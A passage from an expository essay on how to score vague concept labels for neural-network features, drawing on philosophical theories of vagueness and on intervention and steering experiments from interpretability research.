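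Both scores also ignore the order of the texts, because they assess each text separately. Cobreros and colleagues discuss the same problem with two men of borderline height, Fred and Bert. "Fred is tall and Bert is not tall" is tolerantly true even though Bert is slightly taller. Here, the feature doesn't fire on rank 10 but fires on rank 11, and the tolerant score counts both as successes. No line that respects the order could make both successes, since rank 10 is more food-like than rank 11. The gap between the strict and tolerant scores is therefore as wide as the range with no order.

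Cobreros and colleagues reply that saying Fred is tall and Bert isn't would be misleading, even if tolerantly true, because a listener would conclude that Fred is much taller. Like Alxatib and Pelletier, they argue that listeners take a vague sentence in the strongest sense that could make it true, which is usually the strict one. Listeners use the tolerant sense only when the sentence can't be strictly true, as with "he is tall and not tall". This would explain why some students in Alxatib and Pelletier's study accepted that sentence but rejected both of its halves.

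If people do hear labels this way, readers will give a strict reading to the published claim that a feature fires on texts about food, so a researcher who has only a good tolerant score should say so. But the evidence for the theory is mixed. Cobreros and colleagues report another experiment, by Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in which participants read about Susan, a woman somewhere between clearly rich and clearly not rich. More than 55 per cent judged "Susan is rich and Susan is not rich" false, and only about 19 per cent judged it true. However, 39 per cent judged "either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich" false, although supervaluationism makes that sentence true. The participants chose from six answers and saw no picture, so the results are hard to compare with those of Alxatib and Pelletier.

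These findings matter more for judging how people will understand a label than for calculating a score range. The calculation that gives 82 to 89 per cent is correct even if many people reject the statement that a text on wheat prices is "about food or not about food".

### Who decides which lines to allow

Every score range depends on which sharpenings the tester admits, and supervaluationism gives little help in choosing them. Fine treats admissibility as primitive, so the theory uses the notion without defining it. Varzi says it is difficult, both in practice and in principle, to determine what makes a sharpening admissible, and quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett's remark that this is where the "hard work" begins.

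In the food example, an author who wants the label to pass at 85 per cent has to rule out only six lines, the three highest and the three lowest. The author could do this by insisting that ranks 1 to 3 are clearly about food and that ranks 18 to 20 clearly aren't. The remaining lines give scores of 85 to 89 per cent, so the label passes. Calling borderline texts clear is the reverse of the earlier trick of calling clear errors borderline. To prevent both, someone, preferably not the author, should fix the list of borderline texts and their order before anyone sees the activations.

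Carnap's requirements, such as simplicity and fruitfulness, can help a researcher choose one exact replacement for a label. A score range, however, should cover every line compatible with how people use the words. A tester who dropped a line because it was complicated, or because it gave the label a low score, would narrow the range without learning anything about what "about food" covers.

A tester could also ask several speakers to each draw a line through the 20 texts, and admit all of their lines. The philosopher Diana Raffman found that a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the lines through the texts all fell between rank 5 and rank 15, the scores would be between 86 and 89 per cent. This procedure is also an extrapolation, and it tends to make the range too narrow, because another speaker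 could draw a line after rank 2 without misusing the word "food".

Some critics deny that we can learn about a vague word from exact ones. Varzi traces this objection to David Sanford and to Jerry Fodor and Ernie LePore. They might say that part of what "small" means is that some things are borderline small, and no exact version of the word preserves this. One reply is that a vague language is a cluster of precise ones, so studying the cluster is studying the language. Fine replies that knowing how a word could be made more precise is part of understanding it.

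Fine's answer seems enough for scoring, because the tester never claims that "about food" has any one of the 21 exact meanings. But the critics are right that something gets lost. Once a line is drawn, the label has no borderline cases, so the range of scores can't show how vague the label is. A label with no borderline texts in the test set could also score 85 per cent. The tester therefore has to report the number of borderline texts with the range, just as they have to report coverage with a score that leaves those texts out.

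Philosophers also dispute whether "true on every sharpening" deserves to be called truth. Timothy Williamson argues that it lacks properties that truth should have. Nicholas Smith proposes a related theory that avoids the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith would call a sentence "simply true" if it is true on every acceptable interpretation, but only as a convenient way of talking. A tester can also avoid the question, because "The label scores at least 82 per cent on all 21 lines" just reports 21 calculations, and someone who rejects supervaluationism can accept it.

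### Doubts about the ends of the ranking

A tester may be unsure whether the restaurant review at rank 1 is borderline or a clear case. This higher-order vagueness is a problem for any method that sorts texts into three groups. Rory Collins argues in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders* that supervaluationism fails for this reason. Cobreros and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't deal with the problem, because it treats the similarity relation as exact.

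In the food example, the problem can affect the verdict. If ranks 1 to 3 and 18 to 20 are borderline, the result at a pass mark of 85 per cent is undecided, but if they are clear, the label passes. When nobody can say whether those ranks are borderline, it is unclear whether the result is undecided.

Fine suggests a way to stop the regress, at least for languages whose vagueness can be described in levels. A sentence counts as true only if it is true on every sharpening in a widest set, so "anything that smacks of being a borderline case" is treated as a borderline case. The tester would therefore include every doubtful text in the ranking. The result at 85 per cent then stays undecided, which is the cautious answer. Fine admits that the widest set could itself be vague, in which case the regress would continue.

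Counting more texts as borderline can only widen the range, so a tester who applies this rule too broadly will reach no verdicts. If all 100 texts were borderline, the range would reach down to about 50 per cent, because the feature fires on half of them.

A more practical response is to work out how many more texts the tester can treat as borderline before the verdict changes. Suppose the feature fires on the clear cases nearest to rank 1 and stays inactive on the clear non-cases nearest to rank 20. If the tester treats two more texts at each end as borderline, the lowest score falls from 82 to 80 per cent and the label still passes. With three more at each end, the lowest score is 79 per cent and the result becomes undecided. The tester can publish this margin with the range. Readers then need to agree only on whether the tester could have misjudged either end of the borderline region by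 more than two texts, not on exactly where the region begins.

### Labels with no single order

The ordered range works only if the tester can rank the texts, and they may not be able to when a label depends on several qualities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue, brightness and saturation, so that we may be unable to say which is redder. Similarly, a tester may be unable to say whether a report on a trade dispute that mentions beef in every sentence is more "about food" than a short story whose whole plot depends on a single mention of an apple pie.

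D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, study words of this type, such as "healthy". They compare Bill, who has strong muscles and bones but a mediocre heart, with a series of versions of Suzy. Suzy's muscles and bones are always somewhat weaker than Bill's, but her heart is slightly better in each version than in the last. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the final one is at least as healthy, but there is no clear point at which this changes. So "at least as healthy as" can be vague, as well as "healthy".

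This causes trouble for Hans Kamp's older form of supervaluationism, which derives the order from the sharpenings. One person is at least as healthy as another if the first counts as healthy on every sharpening on which the second does. If some sharpenings give more weight to the heart and others to muscles and bones, "Bill is at least as healthy as Suzy" and "Suzy is at least as healthy as Bill" may both be false. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find it more plausible that at least one is true, though it is vague which.

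Using Kamp's account to guide testing would also be circular, because testers need an order before they can decide which sharpenings to admit. They have to get that order elsewhere, for example by asking people which of two texts is more about food.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden's approach combines separate qualities into an overall order. The comparison is vague when there are several acceptable ways to combine them. A tester could extend this approach by drawing every line through every acceptable order and reporting the lowest and highest scores.

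Suppose the original ranking of the 20 texts reflects how often they mention food, and a second ranking reflects how much food matters to their point. The ten texts on which the feature fires come first in the second ranking. Drawing the line after the tenth text then gives a score of 92 per cent, so scores across the two rankings range from 82 to 92 per cent. A compromise between the rankings also stays within this range, as long as it keeps one text above another whenever both rankings do. The label still passes if the threshold is 80 per cent. If the threshold is 90 per cent, the result changes from a failure to undecided, because the feature may be responding to how much food matters.

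The second ranking could also count against the label. If the ten texts on which the feature doesn't fire came first, drawing the line after the tenth text would give 72 per cent, so the label would no longer pass at 80 per cent. The tester therefore has to decide which qualities matter, and which ways of combining them are acceptable, before measuring any activations. A tester who can't rule out any order is left with the original range of 72 to 92 per cent.

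## Scoring by degrees, by a hidden line and by purpose

The label "about food" scores between 82 and 89 per cent on the 100 texts, depending on where the tester draws the line through the 20 borderline ones. A range makes it harder to rank labels or decide whether to rely on one. Three other theories of vagueness let the tester report a single number. Sentences about borderline texts are true to a degree according to the first theory. According to the second, there is a real line that nobody can find, and according to the third, the label's purpose sets the line. All three leave the 72 correct results on clear texts unchanged, so only the borderline texts matter here. Among those, the feature fires on ranks 1 to 7 and 11 to 13.

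### Degrees of truth

Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, argues that an accurate theory of vagueness must allow degrees of truth, usually from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Williams (2011) sets out the argument in a review of the book titled *Nicholas JJ Smith*. On Smith's definition, "bald" is vague because whenever two men have very similar amounts of hair, calling one bald is very close in truth to calling the other bald. If there are only two truth values, then in a row of men with gradually increasing amounts of hair, "he is bald" must jump from true to false between two men who look almost identical. Adding a third value, "neither", replaces that jump with two. On a continuous scale, the sentence can become gradually less true as the amount of hair increases.

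In a related theory, Dorothy Edgington assigns sentences "verities", which measure how close they are to being clearly true and follow the rules of probability (Decock and Douven, 2017).

To turn degrees into a score, the tester can give the text of rank i the degree

d = 1 − i/21.

The restaurant review at rank 1 is then about food to degree 0.95, the item on wheat prices at rank 10 to degree 0.52, and the cheesy film review at rank 20 to degree 0.05. A text of degree d adds d to the label's score if the feature fires on it and 1 − d if it doesn't. The ten texts on which the feature fires have ranks that add up to 64, so they add 10 − 64/21, or 6.95. The ranks of the other ten add up to 146, so those texts add 146/21, which is also 6.95. With the 72 points from the clear texts, the score is 85.9 per cent.

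Under this rule, a small mistake in the ranking changes the score only slightly. Swapping two neighbouring texts changes it by at most 2/21, or about a tenth of a point. With a single sharp line, swapping the two texts on either side of it can change the score by two points.

### False exactness and the source of the degrees

Nobody could defend the claim that the wheat item is about food to degree 0.52 rather than 0.55. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Mark Sainsbury's objection that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Someone who objects to sharp lines gains little from a theory that has infinitely many, such as the line between sentences that are true to degree 0.52 and those that are truer. One possible reply is that iterating can improve a model, since a polygon with many sides is a good model of a circle even though a single straight line is a bad one. Smith's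 reply, according to Williams, is that language doesn't determine a single set of degrees, and that the many acceptable sets put the boundaries in different places.

If the degrees never rise from one rank to the next, the score is a weighted average of the scores for the 21 lines, with each line weighted by the drop in degree at that point. The score must therefore be between 82 and 89 per cent. Giving all 20 texts a degree of 0.5 produces 82 per cent, while giving 1 to the first seven, 0.5 to the next six and 0 to the rest produces 89. If the pass mark is 85 per cent, the tester can decide the verdict by choosing the degrees.

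The formula 1 − i/21 also makes a text's degree depend on which other texts are in the test. If the tester adds ten more restaurant reviews that rank above the wheat item, the wheat item moves to rank 20 of 30 and its degree falls from 0.52 to 0.35, although its text hasn't changed.

Degrees therefore need a source outside the ranking, and the theories give little help in finding one. Decock and Douven point out that Edgington doesn't say what verities derive from, and in *What is Graded Membership?* they add that nobody had given a detailed procedure for determining degrees of membership in a category. They build one from typicality research and conceptual spaces, a framework that treats a concept as a region in a space of qualities. Typicality ratings alone would not be enough, since a recipe for jellied eels is untypical but clearly about food. The share of judges who answer "yes" is another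 possible source, but it reflects slips and missing knowledge as well as vagueness.

Combining degrees causes a different problem. In Smith's theory, an "and" sentence is only as true as its less true part, and an "or" sentence is as true as its truer part. "The wheat item is about food and not about food" is then true to degree 0.48. Williams finds it implausible that we should believe a contradiction this much. The problem doesn't affect the score of 85.9 per cent, because that score adds up texts one at a time, but it does affect labels containing "or". If the wheat item is about food to degree 0.52 and about farming to degree 0.5, it is "about food or farming" only to degree 0.52, although that label seems to fit it very well.

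Williams prefers degrees based on sharpenings, where a sentence is truer the more sharpenings it holds on. A contradiction holds on none, so its degree is 0. The wheat item is about food on 11 of the 21 lines, so with equal weight on each line its degree is 11/21, the same 0.52 as before.

### Comparing degrees with activation strength

Degrees also let the tester check whether the feature responds more to texts that are more about food, which a yes-or-no label does not. Over the 20 borderline texts, the correlation between degree and firing is 0.71. If the feature had instead fired on the texts ranked 11 to 20 and on none of the first ten, the correlation would have been −0.87. A score that left out the borderline texts would be 90 per cent in both cases.

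No single borderline text could refute the label, but a pattern like the second one is strong evidence against it. If the tester has measured the strength of each activation, a rank correlation is better. It uses only the order of the texts, so nobody has to justify a score of 0.52 rather than 0.55.

A low correlation is harder to interpret, because the label "about food" doesn't imply that activation grows with the amount of food in a text. A feature could activate fully on every text above some threshold of food content and not at all below it, or its strength could depend on the length of the recipe. The tester should say in advance whether the claim is that the feature fires on texts about food or that it fires more strongly the more a text is about food.

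### A line that nobody can find

Epistemicists think that "about food" has an exact boundary and that vagueness is our ignorance of where it lies. They argue from ordinary logic that if the first text in a series is about food and the last isn't, some text must be the last one about food. The best-known defence of this view is Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994).

Williamson uses what he calls a margin for error to explain why we can't find the boundary. Suppose it falls just after rank 3, and a judge correctly says that rank 3 is about food. The judge would have said the same about rank 4, which is almost identical, and would have been wrong. The first answer was therefore right by luck, so it doesn't count as knowledge. According to Silk's *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, the account also holds that slight changes in how people use a word can slightly move its boundary,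 so nobody could work out where the boundary is without knowing every detail of that use.

Many philosophers find it incredible that a vague word could divide texts so precisely. Epistemicists reply that these critics overestimate how much of a word's meaning people decide, and that much of it arises by default.

A tester who accepts the theory doesn't know the label's true score but can calculate an expected one. The tester has no reason to favour any of the 21 lines, so each gets a probability of 1/21. The average of the 21 scores is then 1,804/21, or 85.9 per cent, which is exactly the score by degrees. The label reaches 85 per cent on 15 of the 21 lines, so at that mark it has a 71 per cent chance of passing and a 29 per cent chance of failing, which the average alone doesn't show.

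It is debatable whether such probabilities make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Smith's view that we can't even guess that the threshold for baldness is the 400th hair. Hartry Field similarly denies that a rational person can fear having just passed the threshold into old age. Our inability to have such guesses or fears would be strange if there were a threshold and we merely didn't know where it was.

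Epistemicists reply that it is irrational to give all 21 lines a probability of zero, because someone who bet against each line would lose once if one of them is the real boundary. This argument works only if one of the bets would lose, which their opponents deny. Even if the epistemicists are right about the bets, giving the lines equal probabilities is a further assumption. It has the same weakness as the formula for degrees, because adding near-copies of one text raises the probability that the boundary falls among them.

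### Why the two scores agree

Let T be 1 if a text is really about food and 0 if it isn't. A text of rank i is above 21 − i of the 21 lines, so T is 1 with probability d. The label's credit is T when the feature fires and 1 − T when it doesn't. These average d and 1 − d, the same credits as before.

The agreement depends on credit being linear, meaning that it rises in a straight line with d. Some scoring methods use squared error instead, to penalise large errors more heavily than small ones. Let a be 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't. Then the expected squared error with a hidden line is

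E[(a − T)²] = (a − d)² + d(1 − d).

A degree theorist counts only the first term. The second term comes from not knowing which side of the line the text is on. For the wheat item, on which the feature doesn't fire, the squared error is 0.27 by degrees and 0.52 with a hidden line. Subtracting the total error from 100 gives 89.4 per cent by degrees and 85.9 per cent with a hidden line.

The two theories also disagree about what a perfect feature would do. Scored by degrees, a feature whose activation, scaled to run from 0 to 1, equals d on every borderline text makes no errors on those texts. With a hidden line, it loses 3.5 points, because each text really is on one side or the other. The theories disagree less about precision, the share of the texts about food on which the feature fires. The number of texts about food changes with the line, so the average of the 21 precisions (86.4 per cent)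 differs from the precision by degrees (85.9 per cent).

### Hidden answers that judges can reveal

Statisticians already have a method for estimating hidden answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with clinicians who record different answers about the same patient. Their method assumes that each question has a true answer and that judges make errors independently of each other. Applied to labels, it works like this:

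1. Take the majority answer for each text as a first guess at the truth.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each judge is wrong.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to reliable judges.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Weighting judges by their accuracy can give a different answer from the majority's. Suppose one judge is right 90 per cent of the time and says "yes", while two others are right 60 per cent of the time and say "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds for "yes" are 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent.

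This method corrects slips well on clear texts, but it misleads on borderline ones. Suppose 55 of 100 judges say that the wheat item is about food and 45 say that it isn't, and the method has estimated that each judge is right 60 per cent of the time. The odds are then 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, so the method gives "yes" a probability of 98 per cent. An almost even split becomes near certainty because the method treats every disagreement as somebody's mistake.

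An epistemicist agrees with Dawid and Skene that there is a hidden answer but has no reason to accept the 98 per cent figure. All 100 judges learned the word from similar usage and none of them knows where its boundary lies, so their errors aren't independent, and asking another thousand people wouldn't reveal the boundary. The tester should therefore set the borderline texts aside before using Dawid and Skene's method.

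### A line set by purpose

People often apply a vague word by different standards on different occasions. In *Shifting Sands*, Graff (2000) describes a casting agent who rejects an actor for the role of Yul Brynner, who was completely hairless, because the actor isn't bald. The next day, the agent tells him he is bald enough to play Mikhail Gorbachev. Graff explains such shifts by analysing "tall", for example, as "having significantly more height than is typical". What counts as significant depends on people's interests, so the word's boundary moves when those interests change.

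This also explains why we can't find the boundary by looking for it. On Graff's account, two things are the same for present purposes when telling them apart takes more effort than it is worth. Comparing two nearly identical texts draws attention to their similarity, so the line can't then fall between them. Graff concludes that "the boundary can never be where we are looking". But a teacher who splits a class into two basketball teams by height can truly say that the tall children are in the first team, and this would have been just as true if the split had been at a slightly different point.

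A tester can do what the teacher does and let the label's use set the line. A news site that wants to send texts about food to its restaurant section might draw the line after rank 2, which gives a score of 84 per cent. An app that hides such texts from people recovering from an eating disorder needs a broader standard. It might draw the line after rank 12, which gives 88 per cent. With a pass mark of 85 per cent, the label fails for the news site and passes for the app.

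In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane describes when declaring a sharp cut-off is reasonable. A supervisor in an apple-sorting plant might call an 84 mm apple large and an 83 mm one medium. This is sensible if every apple has to go into a crate, the workers can measure the difference, and it is clear in advance which standard will be useful. College admissions officers have good reason to wait, because the best cut-off depends on who else has applied. Testing a claim about model internals is more like sorting apples, since every text has to be classified. Testers also have a special reason to set the cut-off in advance, because someone who had seen the activations could pick the cut-off that most favored the claim.

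Purposes have borderline cases too. MacFarlane objects to Graff's theory on the grounds that a speaker can call an apple large without having decided for whose purposes it is significantly bigger, or bigger than which norm. The news site may likewise have no view on rank 3. The tester can then combine a purpose with a range of lines. If the site would accept any line from rank 1 to rank 4, the label scores between 83 and 86 per cent and the result is undecided. If the app would accept any line from rank 10 to rank 14, the label scores between 86 and 89 per cent and passes.

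Graff's analysis covers adjectives, which come with a scale such as height or cost. Nouns don't come with a scale, and Graff says they would need case-by-case treatment. Most concept labels rely on nouns, so the tester has to supply the scale with a ranking.

Another objection is that the feature's activations are the same whoever uses the label, so it seems odd for a claim about the feature to be true for the app and false for the news site. Graff could reply that "about food" describes how a text relates to someone's interests, so the two users are making different claims. That is a fair answer as long as the tester publishes the purpose with the score, because a reader who sees only "88 per cent" may rely on the label for a use where it would have failed.

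### The rules compared

The table includes the rules that exclude borderline texts, count them all as failures, count them all as successes, or report a range. The last column assumes a pass mark of 85 per cent.

| Rule | Score | What it rewards | What it hides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave borderline texts out | 90%, with 80% coverage | Calling errors borderline | How the feature behaves on 20 texts | Pass |
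| Range over all ordered lines | 82–89% | Calling borderline texts clear | How many texts are borderline | Undecided |
| Strict | 72% | Using few borderline texts | Their order | Fail |
| Tolerant | 92% | Using many borderline texts | Their order | Pass |
| Degrees | 85.9% | Firing on the more food-like texts | Where the degrees came from | Pass |
| Hidden line | 85.9% expected | Doing well on the most probable lines | The choice of probabilities | 71% chance of a pass |
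| Line set by purpose | 84% or 88% | Matching one use | How the label does in other uses | Fail or pass |

The same feature and texts can therefore lead to any verdict, so the tester has to choose the rule before measuring anything.

### Whether the choice depends on the true theory

Legal philosophers have had a similar debate about judges. Silk discusses Scott Soames's example of a judge who has to decide whether a law banning vehicles from a park covers skateboards. If "vehicle" is undefined for skateboards, the judge can consider the law's purpose, allowing them if it was to reduce pollution and banning them if it was to prevent overcrowding. Soames argues that an epistemicist judge can't do this. Such a judge would conclude that skateboards are probably vehicles, because they are more like cars than like things that clearly aren't vehicles, and would apply the ban whatever its purpose.

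By the same argument, an epistemicist tester would have to count the wheat item as about food for every use, because the probability that it is about food is just over one half. Silk replies that the lawmakers' aims may help fix where the hidden boundary lies, so evidence about the aims is evidence about the boundary. If so, an epistemicist testing the label for the news site could put more probability on the lines near rank 2. If the tester put all of it on rank 2, the expected score would be 84 per cent, the same as the score by purpose.

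Silk concludes that theories of vagueness settle much less about legal practice than people think. Stephen Schiffer made a stronger claim in 2001, writing that such theories "have nothing to offer jurisprudential concerns about vagueness". Edgington has suggested that degrees and ordinary two-valued truth are compatible descriptions of the same phenomenon. *Verities and truth-values* rejects this because two-valued truth conflicts with plausible principles about how it would relate to degrees.

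Testers can use any of these scoring rules even if the theories behind them conflict. Someone who believes in degrees can still publish a range of scores over 21 lines, and an epistemicist can use a line that suits the app. The theories lead to different scores under squared error, but the tester can settle that by deciding whether the label describes a graded response or a yes-or-no one. It is better to base the choice of rule on how readers will use the result than on a theory of vagueness. A range suits a label that strangers will use for unknown purposes, a single line suits a label with one known use, and an average helps to rank many labels whose borderline texts are similar.

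Whichever rule the tester chooses, it takes little work to publish the ranked list of borderline texts and mark the ones on which the feature fired. A reader who prefers another theory can then use these 20 results and the counts for the clear texts to calculate the score under that theory.

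## Whether interventions can settle what a vague label leaves open

Counting activations can't show whether a text on wheat prices is about food. In an intervention, researchers change an activation inside the model and observe the effect on the output. If a feature represents food, changing it should change what the model writes about food, and those changes might show what the label covers. Interventions also test whether a neuron affects the output at all, which activations alone can't show. A neuron could fire on every mention of a year and still have no effect on the model's answers to questions about years.

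### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues explain their method, the interchange intervention, with the prompt "The year after Y is". The model has to complete this prompt correctly for every year in the test, so that poor arithmetic can't explain a failure. The tester then

1. runs the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and records the activation of neuron a;
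2. runs it on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", with neuron a set to the recorded value;
3. checks whether the output has changed from "2024" to "2001".

If the model uses this neuron to represent the year, it should now answer as if it had read the source prompt. In symbols,

τ(M_{a←z}(b)) = τ(M(s)).

Here b is the base prompt, s is the source prompt, and z is the activation of a on s. M(s) is the whole model's state on s, and M_{a←z}(b) is its state on b with a set to z. The function τ extracts the behaviour of interest, in this case the predicted year. The measure of success, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of prompt pairs for which the equation holds.

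Huang and colleagues used tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, naming a country's capital and putting a verb into the past tense, each with 256 pairs of prompts. They swapped many neurons at once, choosing them by GPT-4's labels, at random, or by how closely their activations correlated with the relevant tokens. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did about as well as the random ones and far worse than the ones chosen by correlation. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than random ones but still much worse than those chosen by correlation. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80 per cent of the causal effect. That 20 per cent amounts to hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

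This is strong evidence against using GPT-4's labels to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence against any particular label. Huang and colleagues regard one successful task as strong support for a label, whereas a failed task only reduces confidence in it, because another task might succeed. Failures are even harder to interpret when the label is vague. For example, a first-layer neuron that detects numbers and a middle-layer neuron that compares them could both be labelled "numerical values". Swapping the second neuron's activation might have no effect on a task that requires no comparison, even if the label is true. A sharper boundary for "numerical" would not fix this, because the label leaves out what the neuron does with numbers. With the label "compares two numbers", the tester would at least know which task to use.

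The researchers also had to merge similar labels to get enough neurons. They treated "numbers, particularly two-digit numbers" and "numerical values related to quantity" as the single concept of number, so the experiment couldn't test the more specific part of either label.

### A prediction of one word

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested a much more specific prediction on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To find out whether it first identifies the state as Texas, the researchers trained a second network to imitate some of its layers with more interpretable features. They grouped and labelled these features before measuring the effect of any intervention. When they suppressed the "Texas" group in the original model and activated "California"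 features, which they had found using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

We can check whether "Sacramento" is the capital of California without a judge. Each state has only one capital, so the hypothesis rules out every other answer, including "Austin" and "Los Angeles". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use this experiment as their benchmark for checking an explanation. They note as a limit that the features belong to the imitation, although the answer comes from the original model.

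An intervention can work even if the feature labels are inexact, and Lindsey and colleagues call theirs "very rough interpretations". Swapping the "Texas" features for "California" ones could make the model answer "Sacramento" whether or not the "Texas" features also respond to a recipe for Tex-Mex chilli. The swap therefore shows that these features help determine which capital the model names, but not exactly what the label "Texas" covers.

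### When a judge has to read the output

Most labels don't predict one specific word. To test the label "pizza and related food items", a tester would usually steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations (h ← h + αd), then let the model write. If the label is right, the text should be more about pizza and related food. If the model writes about lasagne, the tester still has to decide whether lasagne is related to pizza.

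Suppose, in an invented example, that a tester collects 20 texts with steering and 20 without:

| | Pizza | Other Italian food | No food |
|---|---|---|---|
| With steering | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Without steering | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Between 6 and 14 of the steered texts are related to pizza, depending on where the tester draws the line, so the claim "steering makes most texts related to pizza" is undecided. At most 2 of the unsteered texts are related to pizza. Wherever the line falls, steering therefore adds at least 4 pizza-related texts, which is enough to pass the weaker claim that steering makes such texts more common. Comparing with a control can give a definite result even when individual texts are borderline.

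The middle grade on a rating scale doesn't always mean "borderline". The judge in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) gives 0 if a concept is absent, 2 if it is clearly present, and 1 if it is "somewhat present but not obvious or directly demonstrated". A review of lasagne could reasonably get a 1 for the concept of pizza. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the middle grade is for a concept that is "minimally or awkwardly incorporated". That describes a text that drops the word "pizza" into an unrelated sentence, even though the mention is clear. A fluent review of lasagne doesn't fit any of this second scale's three grades well.

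The judge's grade for the concept can greatly change the overall score. The second study takes the harmonic mean of three ratings, one of which is for the concept. If the other two are both 2, the lasagne review scores 2 when the judge gives the concept a 2, 1.5 when the judge gives it a 1, and 0 when the judge gives it a 0.

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, used stricter controls. They asked AI agents to search 131,072 SAE features for the one that best represented a concept, such as the Portuguese language, and compared the agents' choices with features chosen by experts. A judge model graded texts from 0 to 4. The texts were written with steering, without steering, and with steering of the same size in a random direction. The steering score is the gain over the better of the two controls, as a percentage of the full scale.

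The experts' features scored 98.9 out of 100 for telling texts that express the concept from other texts, including hard negatives such as English texts about Portuguese. Their steering score was 57.8, an average gain of about 2.3 points out of 4. The best agent scores were 92.9 for detection and 31.5 for steering. So features that detect a concept very well can be much worse at producing it. The averages don't show how much of the shortfall comes from borderline texts, because an average gain of 2 points could mean that every text was half about the concept or that half the texts were entirely about it. Testers should publish the number of texts at each grade.

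### Labels written from the output

One response is to base the label on what the feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, which gives a list of the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The second sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then summarises each list as a label.

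To test a label, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. They also ran an easier test of inputs, which a label passed if the feature was more active, on average, on sentences written to fit the label than on unrelated ones.

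For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labels from an improved version of the usual method passed the input test 89.8 per cent of the time but the output test only 39 per cent. For one set of SAE features in GPT-2 small, the usual labels passed the output test 34 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Labels based on promoted tokens did better than the usual labels on the output test and worse on the input test. For one group of features in Gemma 2, they passed the output test 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent for the usual labels. Labels that combined both kinds of information generally did best on both tests.

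Asking a judge which of three sets of texts best fits a label avoids some of the trouble with borderline texts. One feature had the output-based label "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". When the researchers amplified the feature, the model wrote about game tutorials and the video game *FIFA 22*, but also about "a fun night of bowling". The judge only has to decide whether this set is more about gaming than the other two, not whether bowling counts as gaming. The researchers know which set came from the feature, so they can tell whether the judge chose correctly.

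However, a broad label can pass this test just as easily. "Leisure activities" would probably also beat two random features, much as "stop" passes a detection test whose negatives are random passages. A harder test could replace the random features with similar ones, such as a feature for sport.

A label can also leave unclear whether it describes what activates a feature or what the feature causes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires on texts about business and financial competition but promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", so "war" describes its outputs well but its inputs poorly. When they compared input-based and output-based labels for 100 features, 41 per cent of the pairs were similar and 13 per cent were unrelated. In 23 per cent, the output label named a broader concept, and in the other 23 per cent the labels described different aspects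 that made sense together. A tester therefore needs to say which claim they are testing, because evidence against one may not count against the other.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that a feature's association with an answer can differ greatly from its effect on that answer, even when the outcome is a single word. Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The researchers ranked features by how strongly their activations were associated with the model's answers. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making "Turkish" less likely. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but the wider results are consistent with it. Across four model-SAE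 pairs, predictions based on such associations got the direction of an effect right in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, were right in 91 to 97 per cent.

### How strongly to steer

The result of steering can also depend on its strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of the model Qwen3-1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer". When asked about its identity, the unsteered model gave a disclaimer about being an AI 87.5 per cent of the time. At the highest steering strength it gave none, although we would expect amplifying the feature to produce more disclaimers. At half that strength, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead.

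A defender of the label could call philosophical reflection on being a machine a kind of disclaimer, or blame the result on too much steering. The second excuse has some merit, since only a minority of the philosophical samples were fully coherent. In Gemma 2, though, a similar switch from the disclaimer to a collective "we" was cleaner. The researchers found no other coherent switch among the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, so such switches may be uncommon. Trying several steering strengths and reporting only the most favourable one can make a label look better than it is, as can choosing a cut-off after seeing the activations.

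The boundary of successful steering can be vague even when a program can check for the concept. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) classifies steered texts as understeered, successfully steered or oversteered. For the concept "response contains emojis", a program can detect an emoji, but the concept doesn't determine how many emojis make a text oversteered. The study reports a kappa of 0.83 between its automatic labels and people's labels, which is high but could mostly reflect agreement on clear cases.

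### Which description is right

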